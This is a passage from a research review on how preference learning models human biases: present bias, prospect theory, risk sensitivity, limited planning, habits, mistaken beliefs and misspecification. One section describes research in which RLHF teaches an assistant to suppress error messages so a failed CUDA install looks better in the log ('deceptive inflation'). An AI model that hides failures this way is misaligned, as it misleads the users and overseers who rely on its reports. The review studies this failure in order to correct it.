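Here $d$ is the delay between now and the step in question, and the person always acts with $d = 0$. The two types differ in how they predict their own later action $a'$. A *naive* person uses $P(a' \mid s', d+1)$, as if they would still discount each reward by its delay from now. A *sophisticated* person uses $P(a' \mid s', 0)$, which is how they will actually choose.

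In the researchers' example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to doughnuts, but the short route to the café passes a doughnut shop. Another branch of the shop is slightly closer to where they start, in a different direction. Say the café is worth 14, doughnuts are worth 6 and $k = 1$.

| Destination | Steps away | Value from the start | Value from the door of the far doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
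| Near doughnut shop | 3 | 1.5 | – |
| Far doughnut shop | 4 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Café by a detour | 7 | 1.75 | – |

Alice is naive. She sets off for the café by the short route, but goes into the doughnut shop when she reaches it. Beth is sophisticated, so she knows that the short route would end in doughnuts worth 1.2 to her now. She compares the detour with the near doughnut shop and takes the detour.

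A learner that assumes random noise explains both walks poorly. If Alice wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the near shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. A learner that allows for naive planning can explain her walk and put limits on her preferences. Given that $k$ is 1 and doughnuts are worth 6, it can infer that the café is worth more than 10.5, because otherwise she would have gone to the near shop, and less than 18, because otherwise she would have walked past the far one.

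*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains that a sophisticated person still favours the present but is realistic about what they will do later. If we close the detour, Beth goes straight to the near doughnut shop, although she values the café more than twice as much. That walk alone would not let a learner distinguish her from someone who prefers doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner together. In one test it was given three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one ending at the café by way of the detour. It inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so it's unclear whether most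 people would choose it. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These experiments show that observers explain behaviour this way, but not that the explanations are right, because the walkers were fictional.

### Gambles and losses

A Boltzmann-rational person may choose badly, but evaluates a gamble correctly, by its expected reward. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with monetary gambles, changes both parts of that calculation. It replaces each reward $x$, measured as a gain or loss from some reference point, by a perceived value $v(x)$, and each probability $p$ by a decision weight based on $w(p)$:

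$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

An exponent $a$ below 1 makes the second \$100 feel smaller than the first. A λ above 1 makes losses feel larger than equal gains, and a $c$ below 1 makes people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for $a$, 2.25 for λ and, for gains, 0.61 for $c$.

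*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) puts these perceived values into the Boltzmann formula and tests the resulting model on people working with robots. In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so its expected reward was 21. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts that people will build the unstable tower at least half the time. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable one.

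Prospect theory can explain this, but only for some parameter values. With $a = 0.88$ and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower has a perceived value of 14.0 and the unstable one 12.0. But with $c = 0.61$, the 20% chance of success feels like 26%, which raises the unstable tower's perceived value to 15.7, so the model predicts that the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's data would gamble. With $c$ still at 0.61, the model fits the participants if $a$ is below about 0.81.

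This flexibility weakens part of the evidence. The Boltzmann model is the special case of prospect theory in which all these parameters equal 1, so fitting them can only bring the model closer to the data, and Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on the same answers they had used for fitting. They did the same in their driving study, in which 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car that was due back. Running a red light meant a \$500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although stopping was then the worse choice. The prospect model fitted much better than the Boltzmann model in that case, but no better when the chance was 95% and stopping was the right choice. In questions where one option was far better than the other, people chose correctly 93% of the time, so the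 bias mattered mainly when the options were close.

The laboratory test is more convincing because the robot had to predict what new people would do. Ten participants built towers with a robot arm that used either a Boltzmann-rational model of their behaviour or the prospect model. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the arm often reached for the cup they wanted when it used the Boltzmann model. With the prospect model, they finished sooner and the arm moved less far. However, a robot programmed simply to expect the stable tower would have done as well.

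In all these studies, the researchers knew the rewards. A learner that had to infer the rewards could explain the cautious drivers without prospect theory, by concluding that they minded a ticket more than its \$500 price suggests. The studies also involved single decisions, whereas *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends a prospect-style value function to sequences of decisions and gives a method for fitting its parameters to behaviour.

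### Planning for bad odds

Caution can also come from not knowing the odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are offered \$10 for red or \$10 for black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices. But someone who thinks the share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and plans for the worst, assumes a 40% chance of winning from the second urn whichever colour pays.

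Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, build this into IRL. A person who faces an uncertain cost $Z$ evaluates it as

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions that the learner has to infer. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is neutral about risk. If it contains every distribution, the person assumes the worst possible outcome. A well-known measure between these extremes is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

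Suppose a driver is following a car that brakes 30% of the time. Staying close carries a penalty of 10 if the car brakes and 0 otherwise, while hanging back always carries a penalty of 4. A risk-neutral driver stays close, for an expected penalty of 3. A driver who allows for a braking probability of up to 85% puts the expected penalty of staying close at 8.5, and so hangs back. A learner that assumes risk neutrality could explain this choice only by raising the penalty for being close when the car brakes above 13.3. It would wrongly attribute the choice to a stronger dislike of that outcome, rather than to the driver's belief about the odds or caution about them.

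The figures of 30% and 85% come from an experiment in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), a longer report on the same project. Ten people followed an erratic car in a driving simulator. The researchers fitted each model to one minute of a person's driving and tested it on another minute. Allowing for risk reduced the error in predicting the distance between the cars for all ten people, by 3% to 22%. The largest improvement was for the most cautious driver, whose inferred range for the braking probability was 50% to 85%. The two models inferred almost the same costs for this driver, so the improvement came from the set of probabilities.

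This test is better evidence than a closer fit to the original data would be, because it used new data. The model made some mistakes, such as predicting that the most cautious driver would brake early when the cars were far apart. The test could check only the model's predictions, because nobody knew the drivers' true cost functions.

### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the method for training language models from "good" and "bad" labels, takes its name from prospect theory but keeps only part of it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, score an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it, $r = \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Its value is then

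$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\kappa(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\kappa(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and training makes the average value as high as possible. The reference point $z_0$ is the average score of the answers the model would write, which a program estimates cheaply by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. κ sets how quickly the value levels off.

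The reference point and the shape of the curve, which is steepest at that point and flatter on both sides, come from prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power $x^a$ with the logistic function because the exponent made training numerically unstable. They dropped prospect theory's distortion of probabilities because someone rating an answer doesn't see how likely the model was to give every other answer.

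Little remains of loss aversion. Both weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, are 1 by default. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, the researchers recommend giving good ones between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of bad ones, whereas in prospect theory losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. (They suggest the opposite for tasks such as preventing toxic text.)

The shape of the curve greatly affects training. These are the percentages of questions that one 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly on GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and BBH (reasoning tasks).

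| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with the logarithm of the logistic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

One likely reason is that the curves give different weight to mislabelled examples. Suppose κ(r − z₀) is −5 for an answer labelled good, so the label is very surprising. The slope of KTO's curve there is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point, so the example has almost no effect on training. With the logarithm, as in the Bradley-Terry loss, the slope is 0.99, close to its maximum. KTO therefore limits the effect of wrong labels, but it may also ignore correct ones that are hard to learn.

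None of this is evidence that people judge text as prospect theory describes. The preference data behind the table were synthetic, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the curve for gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. KTO maximises the value that an assumed curve gives to answers, whereas RLHF and DPO invert a model of behaviour. It still works as a training method, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

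### Stopping before the best plan is found

People also make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead. A chess player who looks two moves ahead will avoid traps that close within those two moves but fall for any that close on the third. Under the Boltzmann model, the player is equally likely to fall for any two traps that lose a queen, however many moves each takes to close.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent the limit directly. They assume that a person runs a step-by-step planning algorithm and stops after a number of steps $h$ that the learner can't see. In outline, the chance of an action is

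$$P(a \mid s, R) = \sum_h P(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid s, R)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the policy the algorithm has reached after $h$ steps. The learner infers the budgets and the goals together. The researchers tried this on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It did as well as Boltzmann models or better in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill and the difficulty of the task, as they should if they measure thought.

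People can also save effort by planning with ready-made routines. A commuter whose routine is "take the motorway to exit 5" may drive past a shop they want to visit at exit 4 and double back. In Cundy and Filan's hierarchical model, a person chooses among routines as well as single actions, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,o)}$ for routine $o$. The learner can then attribute the extra distance to the routine without inferring that the commuter dislikes exit 4. Cundy and Filan tested the model on people playing a game where they try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Allowing for routines made the model much better at predicting which article a player was trying to reach.

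People can also save effort by leaving things out of the plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* models a driver who picks a set of objects $C$ to attend to and then plans perfectly as if nothing else existed. The probability of picking a set is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H(s,C)\big)$$

Here $V(s,\pi_C)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, $|C|$ is the number of objects, and $H$ is a bias towards or against certain kinds of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in a warm place might be biased against noticing ice.

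Suppose noticing one patch of ice improves the expected outcome by 5 points, and noticing another, next to parked cars, improves it by 20. Subtracting 1 point for the effort of noticing each patch leaves totals of 4 and 19. Without a bias, the driver notices the first patch 98% of the time and the second almost always. A bias of −10 against ice changes the totals to −6 and +9, so the driver nearly always notices only the dangerous patch. With a bias of −100, the driver overlooks both. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern for moderate and strong biases.

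The researchers then tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from their routes. They succeeded for ice and traffic cones but did less well for parked cars, which matter so much that most drivers notice them whatever their bias. In scenes taken from real traffic recordings, about 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate three other biases. But the driver was a program in every test, and the researchers gave the learner the reward function. Inferring biases and rewards together remains to be done.

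### People who do the same thing every time

A modeller may know that a person will probably repeat a mistake without knowing why they make it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone with three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. If the reward function is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of past ones.

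Their solution is to apply the exponential to the whole policy:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π. The person draws a policy once and then sticks to it, so each action is evidence about the next.

Suppose there are only two routes, B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and people have one of two habits: taking A nine days out of ten, or taking B nine days out of ten. If $J$ is the average daily reward and β = 1, the learner initially assigns a probability of 31% to the person having the habit of taking A. After the person takes route A four days in a row, this probability is above 99.9%, and the learner predicts route A on day five with a probability of 90%. The ordinary Boltzmann model gives route A a probability of 27% every day.

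Realistic tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the situation and a few random numbers and returns a policy. Each combination of numbers represents a different set of habits. In a simple game about fetching apples, one number came to control which side of an obstacle the player passed on the way to the tree, and another controlled which side the player passed on the way back.

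The model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens, although its only human data was what it had seen so far of the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

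The two models were also used to train artificial partners, and those trained with the policy version worked better across the three kitchens than those trained with the Boltzmann model. However, the "human" in this test was an imitation program, and partners that could remember its earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't. That is surprising if the model is useful because it adapts to habits.

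Overcooked's reward function is known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave learning an unknown one to future work, though they expect the better predictions to help. But modelling habits also limits what a learner can infer from repeated choices. In the earlier biscuit example, ten days of the same choice made a Boltzmann learner almost certain of the person's favourite. If people always follow a fixed habit, and $J$ is again the daily average, the first choice reveals the habit and the other nine add no information, so the learner remains only 73% confident. It therefore draws more cautious conclusions about people with bad habits, but it also learns more slowly from everyone else.

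### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put many of these models into a common form. A perfect planner can find the value of each state by applying the *Bellman update* until the values stop changing:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Each part of the formula is a place where a person can go wrong.

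| Part | Replacement | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $\max$ | An average that gives better actions exponentially more weight | Random slips |
| $P$ | $P^n$, rescaled to sum to 1 | With $n > 1$, acting as if likely outcomes were certain |
| $P$ | $P\,e^{\omega(r+\gamma V)}$, rescaled | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
| $r$ | $\log(1+r)$ for gains, $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ for losses | Loss aversion, and little sensitivity to large amounts |
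| $r + \gamma V$ | The larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V$ | Caring about the best moment, not the total |
| γ | A smaller γ, or only $h$ updates | Short-sightedness |

For example, an optimist with ω = 1 who faces even odds of winning 2 or losing 2 will act as if the chance of winning were 98%.

Chan and colleagues used these formulas to simulate biased people and measured how much a learner could infer when it knew the bias exactly. In 20 small random environments, every bias they studied except the one based on prospect theory helped the learner at some strength, given enough data. They had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from.

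In one example, a simulated driver has to merge between two cars, and the learner considers four possible reward functions that weight speed differently. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the reward from watching. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if speed matters little to them, but swings off the road to overtake the car in front if it matters a lot. Because this mistake depends on the reward, the learner can infer something about the reward from it.

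| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Average probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 bit | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 bits | 44% |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 25% |

(The last column is a geometric mean, and guessing would give 25%.)

Random slips can help for the same reason, since how often they happen depends on the gap in value between the options. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann-rational person's policy reveals it completely.

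The comparison favours bias somewhat, because the researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made learning harder. The benefit also depends on the learner having the right model. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that machines learn more from them, though in the merging task this would mean teaching drivers to leave the road. They didn't test the idea with real people.

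## What if the person is mistaken, sees only part of what happened, or is still learning?

People can plan perfectly and still do the wrong thing because their information is wrong. Suppose a drinks machine has two unlabelled buttons, and the left one makes coffee while the right one makes tea. Someone presses the left button. They may want coffee and know which button makes it, or they may want tea and have the buttons mixed up. A learner that allows for both has to infer the goal $g$ and the belief $b$ together from the action $a$:

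$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a \mid g, b)$$

The person is certain to press the left button under either explanation, so the last term is the same for both and the press doesn't help the learner choose between them. If half of all people want coffee and 90% know the buttons, the learner should be 90% sure that this person wants coffee, but that confidence comes entirely from its prior. This is one form of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved to be general. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) applies a version of the formula to sequences of actions and avoids the tie by assuming that the person's beliefs are correct.

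Other data can help show whether the person wants the drink the button makes or is mistaken about the button. If the learner knows that the person is fetching coffee for a visitor, the button they press shows which one they believe makes coffee. If they taste the drink and keep pressing the same button, they probably like what it makes. They could also say what they think the button does. Or someone could put a cup of each drink in front of them, so that their choice doesn't depend on the buttons.

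Comparisons help similarly, because they require less prediction than demonstrations. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) suggests that separating people's goals from their beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions when they compare clips. In its model, people judge a clip by adding the rewards within it to the rewards they believe will follow. If two clips end in the same situation, the rewards expected afterwards are equal and cancel out, so the choice depends only on what happened in the clips.

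### Learning how someone thinks a machine works

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use tasks with known goals and start from the idea that actions that look poor in the real world may be nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it. For example, psychologists have found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when judging how objects will move.

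The person in their model follows maximal causal entropy, but plans with an internal model $T$ of what each action leads to, which may differ from the real transition probabilities. The tasks have different rewards but share one $T$. A program can't learn $T$ by recording what followed each action, because the person expected something else to follow. The method works like this instead:

1. The person attempts several tasks whose rewards the learner knows, such as steering to different targets.
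2. The program starts with a guess at $T$ and at the action values $Q_i$ for each task.
3. It adjusts both to make the person's actions as probable as possible, with a penalty wherever the values in $Q_i$ are inconsistent with planning under $T$.
4. It then uses the resulting $T$ to interpret what the person does in tasks whose goal it doesn't know.

With only one target, step 3 has a useless solution, in which the person believes that every button leads straight to the target. Using several targets rules this out, because the same button can't lead to all of them. The researchers also tried limiting $T$ to results that some real action could produce, which assumes that people mix up the buttons but don't imagine impossible moves. This limit helped when a simulated person confused the buttons in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place.

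In another simulation, arrow keys controlled a point's acceleration, but the simulated person believed that the keys controlled its velocity and that there was no inertia. This person kept overshooting the target or leaving the screen. The program recovered the false belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

Reddy and colleagues then tested whether this helps with learning rewards. The simulated person moved around a grid with scrambled buttons. Standard IRL, which assumed that the person knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward function, but it succeeded when it used the inferred $T$. Learning the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. The known goals therefore seem essential, and Reddy and colleagues say that in practice their algorithm usually can't find the right beliefs without them.

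The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 12 participants played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The model of physics that best explained their unassisted play was slower than the real game, and they seemed to underestimate gravity. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

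The help clearly worked, but it's less clear whether it did so by correcting false beliefs. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also seem to be playing a slower game. The craft also flew 30% more slowly with assistance, which could make landing easier whatever the player believed. Nobody knows the participants' real beliefs, and the researchers did not try to infer rewards from human play.

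### Rating behaviour that did not happen

Raters need to know what a machine did, even though they don't have to predict what its actions will do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

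Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model such a rater. The rater sees observations $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about which trajectory $\xi$ produced them. Their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the return they expect under that belief:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\,G(\xi) - \sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o')\,G(\xi)\Big]\Big)$$

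where $G(\xi)$ is the true return. (This belief is about what the machine has done. The beliefs that Dandekar and colleagues study are about how well it will perform later.) Ordinary RLHF credits the rater's judgement to what the machine really did, so it trains the machine to do whatever looks best.

In their main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that suppresses error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes it more. The user sees only the log. A successful installation always appears there, but if the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it or it failed and hid the error.

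Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and a user who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks the two explanations are equally likely. The user then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | Average return as it looks to the user | True average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | −2 | 1 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
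| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 4.5 | 3 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. A suspicious user doesn't necessarily prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better than showing them unless the user is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and the rater overestimates the learned policy's return by more on average. Here the average overestimate is 1.5 for the learned policy, compared with zero when errors are shown.

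Their other failure is *overjustification*, in which the machine gives up true return to stop the rater from underestimating it. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which has a return of 1, but the user values this at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation openly has an average return of −2.5, which the user estimates correctly and rates above either alternative. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

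They prove that these two failures cover every case in which the observations depend only on what happened, without any randomness. Take a policy that looks best but isn't, and compare it with one that is best but doesn't look it. For any policy,

$$\text{apparent return} - \text{true return} = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

The first policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the second, so it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The same result applies to DPO. The gap between apparent and true return would disappear if raters knew exactly how the machine behaves and reasoned perfectly, because their beliefs would then be right on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

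### Correcting for what the rater believed

If developers knew what raters believed, they could attribute each judgement to the behaviour the rater had in mind. Even then, some return functions can remain indistinguishable, because unlimited comparisons reveal only the return the rater expects given each observation, up to a constant. Two return functions produce the same answers if their difference averages to zero under every belief the rater might form.

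In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the user considers both equally likely when they see the log, their answers fit a user who values either kind of success at 10, but also one who values ordinary success at 0 and success with errors suppressed at 20. An assistant that learned the second set of values would always suppress errors, even though the learner had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

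Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. Giving the learner a correct model of the rater's beliefs fixed all but the first CUDA example above. One of the three successes was luck, because the rater's answers also fitted other return functions that would have led to worse policies. They prove that without such ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

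Nobody reading a long log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. A trajectory really has feature $\omega$ to the degree $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, the rater believes it has that feature to the degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, and the rater values the feature at $R_\omega$:

$$\text{true return} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

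Both formulas use the same values, so a learner that knows the rater's beliefs can work out those values from the scores and apply them to the true features. In one of their examples, a rater judges pieces of code by four features. The scores below are added for illustration.

| Code | Vulnerability (as the rater believes) | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
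| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

D contains a vulnerability that the rater missed. From the scores, we can infer that validity is worth 3, a syntax error −2 and simplicity 1. But we can't infer what a vulnerability is worth, or even whether its value is negative, because the rater never thought they saw one.

Code E has the same true features as D, but this time the rater notices the vulnerability and scores the code −7. The learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 and correct D's score from 3 to −7. A learner that assumed the rater had noticed the vulnerability both times could explain the different scores only as noise.

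Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of the believed feature lists. Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as they recognise everything that matters in enough cases. Prior knowledge can replace some of those cases. For example, the learner wouldn't need E if we specified in advance that a vulnerability is five times as bad as a syntax error.

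The difficulty is finding out what the rater believes. Correcting D's score requires knowing both that the code has a vulnerability and that the rater overlooked it. Lang and Forré show that an exact model of the rater's beliefs isn't necessary. A more flexible model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and scores that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. But such a model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one. They propose building one from the internal features of large neural networks, which researchers can partly translate into human concepts, but they have not tested this.

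Developers could also collect better evidence. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings with some expensive ones for which the rater sees everything that happened. Raters could question the machine about what it did, although getting reliable answers from it is an unsolved problem.

### People who are still learning

Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try westerns and musicals before settling on thrillers. Their early choices partly reflect that they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer about the person's preferences if it sees each choice but not how much they enjoyed the result.

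Its least demanding assumption is that the person is a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total reward the person has lost so far compared with always choosing the best option, and a no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can treat such a person's latest choice as their favourite and recommend it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's recommendations lose at most 1 more in total than the person's own choices, because they are the same choices one step later. A similar guarantee holds for chains of choices.

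But the observer can't count on learning anything else. Someone who only watches thrillers has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, and also none if all genres are equally good. Any estimate of the values must be far from at least one of these possibilities, and observing the person for longer doesn't help. The observer knows to recommend thrillers but doesn't know what to recommend when they run out.

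The paper's stronger assumption is that the person is Boltzmann-rational about their current estimates $\hat{R}_t$, and that these estimates approach the true values $R^*$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \left|\hat{R}_t(a) - R^*(a)\right| \le f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. Because this person never stops choosing worse options altogether, the observer can estimate every option's value from how often the person picks it:

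$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\text{share of choices that were } a) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than westerns and β = 1. The person splits their first 20 choices evenly while they are learning, then chooses thrillers 73% of the time. The observer's estimate of the difference is 0 after 20 choices, about 0.78 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. The observer doesn't have to identify and remove the early choices, because later ones outnumber them. If the total error in the person's estimates grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

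This guarantee requires the observer to know β and to see every option chosen at least once, and it is weak for options that the person rarely picks. It also depends on the person continuing to make mistakes after they have learned what they like. If they stop, the observer can again learn only which option is their favourite. The paper also notes that Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe exploration. Someone might watch a western out of curiosity, while expecting to like it less than a thriller, but under the model that choice can only be a mistake.

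The results are all theoretical and assume that the observer only watches. The paper leaves open what the observer could gain by intervening. For example, if the service removed thrillers from the menu, a no-regret learner would eventually reveal their second favourite, but not how much less they like it than thrillers.

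## How wrong can the model be before the inferred preferences go wrong?

No behaviour model is right about everyone, so a learner needs small errors in the model to cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Researchers who have studied this mathematically disagree about whether that holds. Skalse and Abate argue in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and two later papers that even tiny errors can ruin the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that this can happen, but they think it is unlikely and expect more accurate models to give more accurate rewards.

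### When two reward functions are close

A machine uses a reward function to choose between policies, so Skalse and Abate compare reward functions by how they rank policies. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, except for the number of the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.
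- Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average. A ticket that pays 10 half the time and 0 otherwise is worth as much as one that always pays 5.

Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the difference between two reward functions with a *STARC distance*. They first replace each function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, which removes the effects of both. They then scale the two replacements to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order.

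For a single choice between three dishes, the first step just subtracts the average. Suppose soup, salad and pie are really worth 2, 1 and 0.

| Inferred values of soup, salad and pie | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The ordinary distance is largest for the one harmless error. It can also be tiny for a serious one: if the true values were 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the reverse order would be only 0.03 away. The STARC distance tracks the possible damage better. When it is small, a machine that follows the inferred reward can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and when it is large, some choice based on the inferred reward will lose a lot. (Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, 0.5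 is an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart.)

### What each model tolerates

Suppose a learner assumes that people follow model $f$, but they really follow $g$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to this error, up to a distance ε, if a learner with unlimited data always infers a reward function within ε of the true one. They also require the same accuracy when people do follow $f$, and they require that $g$ never produce behaviour that is impossible under $f$. The guarantee must hold for every possible true reward function.

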